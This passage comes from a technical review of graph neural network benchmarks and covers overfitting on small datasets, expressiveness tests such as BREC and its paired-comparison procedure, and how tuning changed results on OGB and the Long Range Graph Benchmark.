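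Their own results give some reason to doubt this explanation. They also tested versions of GINE+ with a maximum distance of one or two bonds. On PCBA, accuracy rose with distance, from 27.4 at one bond to 28.6 at two and 29.2 at three. But the three-bond version also beat the one-bond version on all four smaller datasets, for example by 76.6 to 75.7 on HIV, so the longer distance did no harm there in this comparison.

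The one-bond version is almost the same network as GINE, yet it scored 1.4 points lower on HIV and 4.5 points lower on MUV. Half-point gaps between GINE and GINE+ on these datasets are therefore probably noise.

### What else the added data changed

To test the overfitting explanation, Brossard and colleagues trained both networks on each small dataset together with PCBA. They chose settings and measured performance using only the small dataset. Both networks improved on all four datasets. GINE+ now led on each, but only its 0.9-point lead on ToxCast was larger than the spread between runs. The gap between the networks shifted in favour of GINE+ on all four datasets, which would happen one time in 16 if the direction of each shift were a coin toss.

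The added data did more than increase the number of training graphs:

- PCBA has labels for 128 other biological tests. The networks therefore learned new tasks, and some of these may have rewarded the ability to recognise rings.
- Some test compounds from the small datasets may also appear in PCBA. This is especially plausible for MUV, since both collections come from the public database PubChem. Brossard and colleagues don't discuss overlap.

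The first experiment also used larger networks on PCBA than on the smaller datasets, with five layers and 400 numbers per node state instead of three layers and 100 numbers. GINE+ may have needed the larger network, rather than the larger dataset, to show its advantage.

Hu and colleagues found that GIN overtook GCN after pre-training, but this result has a similar weakness, because pre-training changed what the networks learned from as well as the amount of data. Training GINE and GINE+ on random fractions of PCBA would be a more direct test, since the task would stay the same.

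### Regularisation on small datasets

Regularisation is any change to training that makes a network less likely to memorise its training data. If overfitting holds back expressive networks on small datasets, regularisation should help them more than it helps simpler ones, and it should help most when there are few training graphs.

*GraphCrop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides a rough test of both predictions. At each training step, the method leaves a graph unchanged half the time. Otherwise it keeps a closely connected piece with about 70% of the nodes and gives it the original label. The network therefore trains on many versions of each graph, so memorising any one of them helps less.

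Across ten TU datasets, GraphCrop raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points for GIN and 0.8 for GCN. GIN gained more on eight of the ten. This is the expected direction, but a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time by chance.

Wang and colleagues also trained on random samples of 60% and 80% of the graphs and tested on the rest. They report larger gains with less training data. On PROTEINS, we can compare the 80% samples with their 10-fold cross-validation, which leaves 90% of the graphs available for training. The table shows accuracy in percent.

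| Share available for training | GCN | GCN with GraphCrop | GIN | GIN with GraphCrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| 90% | 73.3 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 74.1 |

The gains were about twice as large at 80%, which suggests that overfitting gets worse with less data. But GCN gained about as much as GIN at both sizes, so GIN, the more expressive network, didn't seem to overfit more. The two networks stayed within 0.3 points of each other throughout.

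Increasing the training set from 80% to 90% of the data adds only about 110 graphs. These alone seem unlikely to explain an accuracy gain of more than three points, so differences in how Wang and colleagues split the data may have contributed. The test set also shrinks as the training set grows. The dataset is too small for a useful learning curve, which plots performance against the number of training examples.

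### Learning curves on large datasets

Liu, Mao and colleagues, in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws on Graphs*, measured learning curves over a wider range. They trained GIN on between 10% and 100% of the training graphs in PPA and in PCQM4Mv2, a collection of 3.7 million molecules with a numerical property to predict. The error followed a curve of the form

$$\text{error} = a\,X^{-b} + \varepsilon_\infty,$$

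where $X$ is the amount of data and $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. (For classification, they add a constant to $X$ so that the error stays finite without any data.) The curves fitted closely, explaining about 98% of the variation on both datasets, and GCN behaved similarly.

Wider networks generally performed better even with a tenth of the data, so there was little sign of overfitting from extra parameters at these sizes. This does not show whether greater expressiveness causes overfitting, because a wider GIN is still limited by 1-WL.

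Two of their other findings matter for comparing architectures. First, the best depth varied. On PPA, three layers worked best for GCN and four for GIN, so a comparison at one fixed depth could favour either. Second, the total number of edges was a better measure of the amount of data than the number of graphs. In a synthetic task with graphs of very different sizes, the number of edges explained 94% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 84% for the number of graphs. Measured by edges, DD is ten times as large as PROTEINS, but the two have almost the same number of graphs, and therefore of labels.

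Liu and colleagues didn't examine whether the gap between GIN and GCN changed as the training set grew. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a simple network has an error of $0.16 + 1.5/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ training graphs, and a more expressive one has an error of $0.10 + 3/\sqrt{N}$. The more expressive network's error has a lower limit, but it needs more training graphs to get close to that limit.

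| Training graphs | Simple network, accuracy (%) | More expressive network, accuracy (%) | Lead of the more expressive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 | 60.0 | −9.0 |
| 625 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 1.0 |
| 3,600 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 3.5 |
| 22,500 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 5.0 |

IMDB-BINARY has 1,000 graphs, so 10-fold cross-validation trains on 900 at a time. If the more expressive network were truly one percentage point more accurate, a paired test on all 1,000 graphs would usually show no significant difference, even though that network would be clearly better with more data.

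### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The clearest test would vary the architecture, the number of training graphs and the epoch rule together, with the same large test set throughout. None of these four studies does all of this:

| Study | Architectures | Training data | Epoch rules | Same test set throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Graph Representational Learning* | seven levels of expressiveness | one size | best validation and last | yes |
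| Brossard and colleagues | GINE+ and several rivals | with and without PCBA | one | yes |
| Wang and colleagues | GCN and GIN | 60% and 80% | early stopping | no |
| Liu and colleagues | GCN and GIN, on separate curves | 10% to 100% | best validation | yes |

With a dataset the size of PPA, researchers could set aside 20,000 graphs for testing, enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.6 points between two networks that disagree on 10% of graphs. They could then train on random samples of, say, 150, 600, 2,400, 9,600 and 38,400 graphs, with several samples at each size. Because the test set never changes, any change in the gap would come from training.

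The architectures should include a structure-blind baseline, GIN, and at least one network that is more expressive than GIN and has a similar number of parameters. Researchers should tune each architecture, including its depth, separately at every training-set size. They should train until the training loss levels off, not for a fixed number of epochs. They can compare rules for choosing which epoch's score to report without extra runs, because every score can be recorded from the same training curves.

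If the more expressive network has lower test accuracy on small training sets but higher test accuracy on large ones, the small sets mask its advantage. Overfitting would be a likely reason, especially if its training accuracy is high at both sizes. In that case, regularisation should let it overtake the other network with fewer training graphs.

A constant gap between the curves would mean that the advantage existed even at small training sizes, and the small benchmarks had too few test graphs to detect it. If the curves coincide at every size, the extra expressiveness probably doesn't help with that task, or the network never learns to use it. The gap could also shrink as the training set grows, if the more expressive network learned the right rule from a few examples while the simpler one needed many more to approximate it.

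A gap that appears only at the last epoch would again suggest overfitting or unstable training. Repeating the comparison at several training set sizes would help distinguish the two, because overfitting should decrease as the training set grows, whereas instability might not.

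## Can tests built for the purpose show differences in expressiveness?

Researchers can build datasets from graphs that 1-WL cannot separate. GIN can do no better than chance on such a dataset, so any network that beats chance must be more expressive than GIN. These tests show large differences between architectures, but researchers disagree about whether those differences matter for real tasks.

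### CSL and EXP

Each graph in CSL (circulant skip links) is a ring of 41 nodes, with extra edges joining each node to the nodes a fixed number of places away in either direction. The dataset has 150 graphs, 15 renumbered copies for each of ten skip lengths, and the task is to predict the skip length. Every node in every graph has four neighbours, so 1-WL gives them all the same colour, and a network limited by 1-WL scores 10%.

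EXP has 1,200 graphs, each made of two unconnected parts. One part encodes a logical formula, and the label is whether the formula can be satisfied. The formula parts come in pairs that 1-WL can't separate, one from each class. The other part is the same for both graphs in a pair and only adds noise. A network limited by 1-WL therefore scores 50%.

*An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) reports that most recent networks that go beyond 1-WL score close to 100% on both CSL and EXP. The datasets therefore show whether a network exceeds 1-WL, but give little information about how far. CSL also contains only ten distinct graphs, not counting renumbered copies, and EXP has only three essentially different pairs.

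A third dataset, SR25, is much harder but separates networks just as coarsely. It has 15 graphs, each in its own class. Most networks score 6.67%, or one in 15, while a few score 100%.

### The 400 pairs in BREC

Wang and Zhang built BREC to give finer-grained results. It has 800 different graphs, arranged in 400 pairs, with 10 to 198 nodes each. The nodes have no distinguishing features, and 1-WL cannot tell the two graphs in any pair apart.

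Stronger tests provide a scale of difficulty. The $k$-WL test colours ordered groups of $k$ nodes instead of single nodes. 2-WL is no stronger than 1-WL, so 3-WL is the next step up. (Some papers number the tests differently. *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) lists BREC's 3-WL result as 2-WL because it follows another convention.)

The table shows how many pairs each test separates. The figures for 4-WL and 5-WL come from Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*.

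| Family | Pairs | 3-WL | 4-WL | 5-WL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Regular | 140 | 50 | 140 | 140 |
| Extension | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | 60 | 80 | 99 |
| Total | 400 | 270 | 380 | 399 |

- Basic pairs are small, irregular graphs that Wang and Zhang found by exhaustive search.
- Regular pairs are graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. In 50 pairs that is the only condition. The other 90 satisfy stricter ones, and 3-WL fails on all of them.
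- Extension pairs come from a theoretical comparison of four ways to strengthen GNNs. Their difficulty lies between 1-WL and 3-WL.
- CFI pairs use a 1989 construction by Cai, Fürer and Immerman that can defeat $k$-WL for any chosen $k$.

The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph are a well-known pair of regular graphs with 16 nodes each. The nodes of the rook's graph are the squares of a 4×4 chessboard, and edges join squares in the same row or column. In both graphs, every node has six neighbours and any two nodes have exactly two neighbours in common, so 3-WL cannot distinguish them. But the rook's graph has eight groups of four mutually joined nodes, one for each row and column, while the Shrikhande graph has none.

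### Deciding whether a network has separated a pair

Wang and Zhang train a separate network for each pair. They considered a single classifier with 800 classes, but its accuracy would have depended on more than expressiveness. Training instead pushes the outputs for the two graphs apart by minimising

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{f(G)\cdot f(H)}{\|f(G)\|\,\|f(H)\|}\right),$$

which reaches zero once the two output vectors are at right angles or further apart.

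The next step is to check that the outputs really differ. Renumbering a graph changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, so rounding can slightly change the output. Some networks also use random numbers. To measure this noise, Wang and Zhang make $q$ randomly renumbered copies of each graph and compute the differences $d_i = f(G_i) - f(H_i)$. They then apply Hotelling's test, which extends the familiar t-test to vectors:

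$$T^2 = q\,\bar{d}^{\,\top} S^{-1}\,\bar{d}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference and $S$ measures how much the differences vary. A large $T^2$ means the average difference is large compared with this variation.

Suppose the output is a single number and there are ten copies. If the differences average 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.001, then $T^2 = 10 \times 3^2 = 90$, far above the 5% threshold of 5.1. If the standard deviation is 0.01, $T^2$ is only 0.9, and the same average difference could easily be noise.

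A second test guards against false positives by comparing one of the graphs with renumbered copies of itself. A pair counts as separated only if the result exceeds the threshold for the two different graphs but not for the renumbered copies. Wang and Zhang call the whole procedure Reliable Paired Comparison (RPC).

A simple cut-off would be much less reliable than RPC. When Wang and Zhang counted any gap above 0.0001 as a separation, PPGN appeared to separate 392 pairs, even though it can't be more expressive than 3-WL, which separates 270. It also appeared to separate 189 graphs from copies of themselves. With RPC, it separated 233 pairs, which is consistent with the 3-WL limit.

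### What the networks separated

Wang and Zhang tested 16 networks. The table shows eight of them, plus GIN from Yu and colleagues' comparison.

| Network | Main idea | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | plain message passing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graphormer | attention with shortest-path distances | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 |
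| NGNN | message passing on a subgraph around each node | 59 | 48 | 59 | 0 | 166 |
| DropGNN | random removal of nodes | 52 | 41 | 82 | 2 | 177 |
| PPGN | a state for each pair of nodes | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| SSWL_P | a more expressive subgraph design | 60 | 50 | 100 | 38 | 248 |
| GSN | counts of small substructures as features | 60 | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 |
| KP-GNN | messages from several distances, with nearby structure | 60 | 106 | 98 | 11 | 275 |
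| I²-GNN | subgraphs with better cycle counting | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |

These differences are far larger than those on the TU datasets. But the total can be misleading, because it depends on how many pairs of each family Wang and Zhang chose to include. Neither I²-GNN nor the 3-WL test is simply more expressive, since I²-GNN separates 11 more pairs in total but only 21 CFI pairs, compared with 60 for 3-WL.

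BREC also separates networks less finely than one would expect from its 400 pairs. Six of the 16 networks each distinguish 60 Basic, 50 Regular and 100 Extension pairs. Their scores differ only on the CFI pairs, where they range from 1 to 38.

### Theoretical and realised expressiveness

Wang and Zhang use "realised expressiveness" for what a network separates in practice, and BREC shows that this can differ from what its architecture could separate in theory. PPGN is theoretically as powerful as 3-WL and matches it on three families, but it separates only 23 of the 60 CFI pairs that 3-WL separates. Each layer imitates one round of the 3-WL test, and the CFI graphs are large, so information needs many layers to travel across them. Wang and Zhang found that adding layers stops helping beyond some depth, possibly because the states of different nodes become too similar.

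FloydNet, by contrast, separated exactly the same 270 pairs as the 3-WL test. Like PPGN, it keeps a state for each pair of nodes. Yu and colleagues proved that it can't exceed 3-WL, but not that it reaches 3-WL. There was reason to doubt that it would, because it combines information by weighted averages, which can lose counts. A network with a stronger guarantee can therefore separate fewer graphs in practice than one with a weaker guarantee.

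Training matters for some designs. DS-GNN, a subgraph network, separated 80 pairs with random weights and 222 after training. GSN separated 254 either way.

Wang and Zhang also tuned settings such as subgraph size and reported the best results. This would inflate the scores on an ordinary benchmark, but it is less of a problem here because one genuine success is enough to show that some version of the network can separate a pair.

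### How much room is left

In 2024 Wang and Zhang described BREC as "far from saturation" because the best network separated 70.2% of its graph pairs. Adding counts of small patterns to PPGN raised the record to 76.25% the same year, according to *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026).

Recent methods have separated nearly all the pairs. *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* (Yang, 2026) separated 359 by applying 3-WL to the line graph, which has a node for each edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. Yu and colleagues extended FloydNet from pairs of nodes to groups of three and four. Under RPC, the version for groups of three separated 380 pairs and the version for groups of four separated 399, leaving only one CFI pair unseparated. These results matched those of 4-WL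 and 5-WL, respectively, on every pair.

These results require a lot of computation. With groups of $k$ nodes, computing time per layer grows roughly as $N^{k+1}$ for a graph with $N$ nodes. An average DD graph has 284 nodes, so the four-node version would have to consider about 1.8 trillion combinations in each layer. BREC is thus nearly saturated if computing time doesn't matter, but it can still separate networks that need less computation. For example, *Spectral Graph Neural Networks are Incomplete on Graphs with a Simple Spectrum* (2025) tested networks that use a few eigenvectors of the graph. These networks separated 53.5% of all pairs but only 4% of the CFI pairs.

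*Graph Homomorphism Distortion* (Carrasco, Zaghen and colleagues, 2025) computes a distance between graphs without training a network. The best version of this method separated every pair, but under a different rule, which counted any distance above 0.001 as a separation. That version estimates the distance from random samples, so some of the measured difference could be sampling noise, which RPC's second test is meant to catch.

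Other papers depart from the official procedure too. *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) uses random weights, a cut-off of $10^{-6}$ and a check on renumbered graphs. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) ran RPC on only the first 260 pairs because training a network for each of the 400 took too much computation. BREC scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same rule and the same pairs.

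A high score also doesn't show that the network is responsible for it. In *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, a set of standard graph statistics separated more pairs than any GNN in Wang and Zhang's study. *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gave a network a feature describing the shortest cycles through each edge. The network separated every Basic pair and 82% of the Extension pairs, but none that the feature couldn't separate alone.

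### Do these pairs matter?

In *What Expressivity Theory Misses*, Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2025) argue that the field's focus on separating graphs is misguided. They first object that hard pairs are rare in practice, as Zopf's audit showed. BREC contains only hard pairs, and its graphs lack the node features that often make real graphs easier to separate. We therefore can't use a network's BREC score to predict how many more molecules it would classify correctly on NCI1.

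Second, a yes-or-no test ignores how similar two graphs are. Changing one edge of a large molecule usually makes a different graph, but the two molecules may behave almost identically. A useful network should often give them similar outputs, whereas BREC's training procedure rewards the network for making their outputs different.

Third, separating a pair doesn't show that a network can learn a useful function. In BREC, the network trains on the same two graphs it is tested on, so it never has to generalise. Kemper and colleagues show that expressiveness can mislead, using a simple task in which a node must output the feature of a marked node some distance away. Their networks had five layers, so information could in theory travel five steps. At that distance, every network failed except a GCN with a virtual node, which is connected to all the other nodes. GSN and two other designs more expressive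 than GCN were among those that failed. The virtual node gives information a shorter route without making the network more expressive.

A diagnostic test only needs to measure one property well. Wang and Zhang designed BREC to measure whether a model can tell two graphs apart, and to keep other influences out. If a model still fails on a pair after careful training, the failure is informative and may show which structures the design misses.

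A purpose-built test also removes shortcuts. Wang and Zhang note that a network may seem to count a substructure when it is using a correlated property instead, as GIN may have done in Li and colleagues' synthetic data. BREC rules out the simplest shortcuts, such as differences in size or in the number of neighbours, because 1-WL cannot tell its paired graphs apart.

This reply justifies using BREC to check a claim about expressiveness, but using BREC to choose a network for a real task requires evidence that the task depends on the distinctions BREC tests.

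### Measuring difficulty instead of possibility

Several recent proposals replace the yes-or-no question with a graded one. Kemper and colleagues measure how hard it is for the necessary information to reach a node. They modify 1-WL so that each message may get lost. In a ring, a node has two neighbours and also keeps its own state, so each of these three messages survives with probability 1/3. The message-passing complexity of a task is

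$$\mathrm{MPC} = -\log P(\text{the surviving messages are enough to determine the answer}).$$

If a node in a long ring needs information from two steps away, a two-layer network has only one route for it. Both messages along that route survive with probability 1/9, so the complexity is at least $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. Each additional step, with a matching layer, adds about 1.1 to this bound. If the network can't solve the task at all, the probability is zero and the complexity is infinite, so the older theory's impossibility results still hold under this measure.

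In several experiments, accuracy fell as complexity rose. For example, when nodes only had to remember their initial features, most networks became less accurate as layers were added, and the complexity rose. According to the standard theory, this task is possible at every depth. However, GraphSAGE and one other network stayed perfectly accurate because they had connections that carried earlier states forward. The complexity measure ignores these connections. Another limitation is that researchers seldom know exactly what function a real task requires, so they have to compute the complexity of a simpler substitute, such as finding rings in molecules.

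Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, study networks with random node features, which can in principle separate any two different graphs. They average the output over many trials and grade separation by the number of trials it takes. If the average outputs for two graphs differ by $\Delta$, the number of trials that guarantees telling them apart grows as $1/\Delta^2$, so a gap one tenth as large needs a hundred times as many. For a fixed number of possible feature values, they also construct pairs of graphs for which the required number of trials grows exponentially with graph size, although 3-WL separates all these pairs. A yes-or-no test would count the random network as able to separate them, even though it could never run enough trials to do so when the graphs are large.

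A third approach compares distances. *Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses the tree distance, which looks for the best way to match the nodes of two graphs, allowing fractional matches, and measures how much their edges still disagree. Sverdlov asks for a network $F$ whose outputs preserve a suitable distance $D$ between graphs:

$$c\,D(G,H) \le \|F(G)-F(H)\| \le C\,D(G,H), \qquad 0 < c \le C.$$

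The lower bound prevents clearly different graphs from having almost the same representation, and the upper bound prevents small changes to a graph from greatly changing its representation. The closer $C/c$ is to 1, the more faithfully the network preserves distances.

This measures something BREC can't. Sverdlov's network did well on the long-distance tasks but can't separate any of BREC's 400 pairs, because it has only the power of 1-WL. Conversely, the distance $D$ for such a network must be zero whenever 1-WL can't separate two graphs, as with the six-node ring and the two triangles, so preserving $D$ perfectly would not help a network tell those graphs apart.

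## Do larger and newer graph benchmarks separate architectures?

Since 2020, several teams have built replacements for the TU datasets, with more graphs, fixed splits and shared training rules. Networks' scores differ more on these than on MUTAG or PROTEINS, but several early gaps shrank or reversed once researchers properly tuned the lower-scoring networks.

### Medium-sized datasets with a parameter budget

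*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* set out to collect datasets that "statistically separate" GNNs and are small enough for academic labs. Its current version has 12 datasets. To keep networks from scoring higher just because they are larger, it gives each one about 100,000 trainable parameters, or 500,000 in a second comparison.

Two of the datasets are molecular. ZINC has 12,000 molecules, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. The target is a score computed from solubility, ease of synthesis and the number of long rings, which plain message passing can't count in general. AQSOL has 9,823 compounds with measured solubility, split into 7,831 for training, 996 for validation and 996 for testing. Its scaffold split keeps molecules with the same core structure in the same subset, so the test molecules have cores that the network didn't see in training.

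The table shows average test errors over four runs. GatedGCN is a message-passing network that learns how much of each neighbour's state to let through. 3WLGNN keeps a state for every pair of nodes and can distinguish graphs as well as the 3-WL test. Both use bond types here.

| Network | ZINC, 100k | ZINC, 500k | AQSOL, 100k | AQSOL, 500k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-blind baseline | 0.706 | – | 1.744 | – |
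| "Vanilla" GCN | 0.459 | 0.367 | 1.483 | 1.458 |
| GCN, second version | 0.416 | 0.278 | 1.372 | 1.333 |
| GIN | 0.387 | 0.526 | 1.894 | 1.962 |
| GatedGCN | 0.375 | 0.282 | 1.295 | 1.308 |
| GatedGCN with positional encoding | – | 0.214 | – | 0.996 |
| 3WLGNN | 0.256 | 0.303 | 1.042 | 1.052 |

The most expressive network had the lowest error on both datasets at the smaller budget, but GatedGCN with a positional encoding did best at the larger one. A positional encoding gives each node extra features describing its place in the graph, which can also make a network more expressive than 1-WL. These results are some of the better evidence that extra expressiveness can help on real molecules, though 3WLGNN took about 11 hours to train on ZINC, while the small GCN took only a few minutes.

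GIN's results don't fit a simple ranking by expressiveness. On ZINC, it beat both versions of GCN at 100,000 parameters but lost to both at 500,000. At the larger size, even its training error was high (0.444, against 0.128 for vanilla GCN). On AQSOL, it did worse than the baseline that ignores graph structure, despite fitting the training data much better, which suggests overfitting.

### The Open Graph Benchmark

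*Open Graph Benchmark* (OGB, 2020) introduced much larger datasets, public leaderboards and data splits that imitate real use. In its co-authorship dataset, for example, networks train on collaborations up to 2017 and predict those of 2019. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues note that teams submitting to the leaderboard must also report their validation score, number of parameters and some information about tuning.

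The four main graph-level datasets are HIV, PCBA, PPA and code2, which has 452,741 graphs of computer programs. In *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2025) collected baseline scores from earlier work. GIN led GCN by 2.3 points on HIV and 2.5 on PCBA in those scores. On PPA, which has 158,100 graphs, GIN scored 68.9% and GCN 68.4%, with a standard deviation of about one point across runs. The two were also nearly tied on code2. However, GatedGCN reached 75.3% on PPA, so the dataset can separate some message-passing networks even though it does not separate GIN from GCN.

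### The Long Range Graph Benchmark

A message-passing network with five layers can't carry information between atoms that are ten bonds apart. Graph transformers avoid this limit because each node can draw on every other node directly, with learned weights. Dwivedi, Rampášek and colleagues (2022), in *Long Range Graph Benchmark*, argued that existing datasets gave transformers little chance to show this advantage, because the graphs were small or the tasks depended on local structure. They built five datasets with tasks that should need distant information:

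| Dataset | One graph is | Task | Graphs | Training / validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC-SP | a photo divided into patches | classify each patch (21 classes) | 11,355 | 8,498 / 1,428 / 1,429 |
| COCO-SP | a photo divided into patches | classify each patch (81 classes) | 123,286 | 113,286 / 5,000 / 5,000 |
| PCQM-Contact | a small molecule | find distant atoms that are close in 3D | 529,434 | 476,490 / 26,472 / 26,472 |
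| Peptides-func | a peptide | predict its biological functions | 15,535 | 70% / 15% / 15% |
| Peptides-struct | a peptide | predict properties of its 3D shape | 15,535 | 70% / 15% / 15% |

All networks had about 500,000 parameters. On Peptides-func, the best transformer had an average precision of 64.4%, compared with 60.7% for the best message-passing network. On Peptides-struct, the best transformer had an error of 0.253, compared with 0.336 for the best message-passing network. Dwivedi and colleagues concluded that transformers significantly outperform message passing on these datasets. Their COCO-SP results supported this less strongly, since GatedGCN, a message-passing network, scored 26.4% and the best transformer scored 26.2%.

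### Where the transformers' lead went

In *Where Did the Gap Go?*, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) tuned three of the message-passing networks and GPS, a transformer that also uses message passing. They searched the same kinds of settings for each model, including depth, dropout and positional encoding, and kept to the 500,000-parameter budget. The table shows scores before and after tuning. The Peptides-struct scores are errors, so lower is better, and the other scores are percentages.

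| Dataset | GCN | GINE | GatedGCN | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func | 59.30 → 68.60 | 54.98 → 66.21 | 60.69 → 67.65 | 65.35 → 65.34 |
| Peptides-struct (error) | 0.350 → 0.246 | 0.355 → 0.247 | 0.336 → 0.248 | 0.250 → 0.251 |
| PascalVOC-SP | 12.68 → 20.78 | 12.65 → 27.18 | 28.73 → 38.80 | 37.48 → 44.40 |
| COCO-SP | 8.41 → 13.38 | 13.39 → 21.25 | 26.41 → 29.22 | 34.12 → 38.84 |

On both peptide datasets, all three message-passing networks went from performing worse than GPS to performing better. GCN, the simplest, matched the best result then known on Peptides-struct.

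Most of that improvement came from the prediction head, the part of the network that turns the readout into a prediction. Dwivedi and colleagues had used a single linear layer. When Tönshoff and colleagues replaced it with a two-layer MLP and changed nothing else, almost the whole gap on Peptides-struct disappeared. The targets seem to depend nonlinearly on the whole molecule. A transformer can model this dependence inside its layers, but a message-passing network doesn't combine information from the whole molecule until the readout, and a linear layer after that can't model the nonlinearity.

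Every network improved on the two photo datasets, partly because the input features were put on a common scale, which earlier work had mostly neglected to do. GPS's lead over GatedGCN shrank from 8.8 to 5.6 points on PascalVOC-SP but grew from 7.7 to 9.6 on COCO-SP, so better tuning doesn't always bring architectures closer together.

PCQM-Contact had a different problem, in how predictions were scored. Its metric depends on how highly a network ranks a true contact among the candidates. Dwivedi and colleagues specified that other true contacts should be excluded from the ranking, but their code left them in. Removing them raised scores by about 3 points for the same predictions. Also removing contacts between an atom and itself, which are meaningless, added another 10 points and put GPS slightly ahead again after tuning had erased its lead.

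Tönshoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the ties outside the photo datasets. Either networks can solve these tasks without long-range information, or transformers are no better at using it. We can't tell which from the scores, because nobody had established how far information must travel in each task. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of this range and uses it to check how much common tasks depend on long-range information.

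Others have built new tests. *GLoRa*, by Zhou, Kharlamov and Kostylev, uses a task whose answer depends on whether a graph contains a certain long path. *LRIM*, by Mathys, Christiansen and colleagues, uses a physics-based task that provably requires information from distant parts of the graph. Dwivedi and colleagues had avoided tasks with such proofs because they thought these would often lead to toy datasets.

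### Standard techniques added to old networks

Luo and colleagues extended the re-examination to 14 datasets from all three collections, although four of the tasks involve labelling nodes in many separate graphs. They took GCN, GIN and GatedGCN and treated six common techniques as settings to tune:

- Edge features: messages include information about the edge, such as the bond type.
- Normalisation: each layer rescales its outputs to a common average and spread, which steadies training.
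- Dropout.
- Residual connections: each layer adds its input to its output, which makes deeper networks easier to train. Luo and colleagues tried up to 20 layers.
- Feed-forward networks: a small MLP follows each round of message passing, as in a transformer.
- Positional encoding: each node gets the probabilities that a random walk starting there will be back after a given number of steps.

A plus sign marks the enhanced versions in the table. ZINC scores are errors, and the rest are percentages on each dataset's usual measure. The last column gives the best competing network that used no extra pre-training data, usually a transformer.

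| Dataset | GCN | GCN+ | GIN | GIN+ | GatedGCN | GatedGCN+ | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC (error) | 0.367 | 0.076 | 0.526 | 0.065 | 0.282 | 0.077 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR10 | 55.7 | 69.8 | 55.3 | 69.6 | 67.3 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Peptides-func | 68.6 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 70.6 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| COCO-SP | 13.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 24.8 | 29.2 | 38.0 | 39.6 |
| HIV | 76.1 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 76.9 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
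| PCBA | 20.2 | 27.2 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 29.8 | 29.7 |
| PPA | 68.4 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 80.2 |

At least one enhanced network ranked in the top three on each of the 14 datasets, and an enhanced network came first on eight. Most of the competing scores come from earlier papers. Luo and colleagues retrained the transformers with the same range of settings, but the results were no better than the published scores.

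GIN is more expressive than GCN in theory, but this gave it no consistent lead once both networks had the extra techniques. The plain GIN beat the plain GCN on HIV and PCBA, but GCN+ beat GIN+ on both, and on 11 of the 14 datasets overall. Many of the gaps between GCN+ and GIN+ are tiny.

The enhanced networks are also sometimes more expressive than "classic" ones. With the positional encoding, even GCN+ can tell the six-node ring from the two triangles, which 1-WL can't do. This works because a random walk is never back at its starting node after exactly three steps in the ring, but is back with probability 1/4 in the triangles.

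The encoding's benefit depended on the dataset. On ZINC, removing it raised GIN+'s error from 0.065 to 0.123 and GatedGCN+'s from 0.077 to 0.174. ZINC's target depends on rings, which may explain the increase, but the encoding could also simply make useful information easier to learn. On PPA, GCN+ and GIN+ did better without the encoding and slightly beat GPS, so matching a strong transformer there doesn't seem to require expressive power beyond 1-WL.

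Removing other implementation techniques can easily make an architecture look weaker than it is. On CLUSTER, a synthetic dataset with six classes, GCN+ scored 77.1% with normalisation and 16.6% without it, which is about what guessing would give.

Large datasets can also be worse at separating models than their size suggests. A test set with a tenth of the compounds in the HIV dataset would have only about 144 active ones, so a ROC-AUC of 80% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The top scores on HIV are so close that we should treat them as tied, even in a paired comparison.

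### How things stand in late 2026

By 15 October 2026, Ritzert's leaderboard had 27,723 results on 111 datasets. Language models had extracted these results from the tables of 885 peer-reviewed papers. Among datasets with results from at least five papers, message-passing networks hold the best score on 47.2% and graph transformers on 39.1%, with ties shared equally. These shares have been stable for two years. On graph-level tasks alone, transformers lead slightly, 49.6% to 43.0%.

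Weak baselines are still common. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method has a score significantly below one that another paper had already published for it. Ritzert measured how much of the gap between the lower score and the record the better score would close. For example, if a paper reports 60% for a baseline when another paper had reached 66% and the record is 70%, the better score closes 60% of the gap. The better score would close at least half the gap for 38.5% of the outdated scores analysed, and for 75.0% of those on the Long Range Graph Benchmark.

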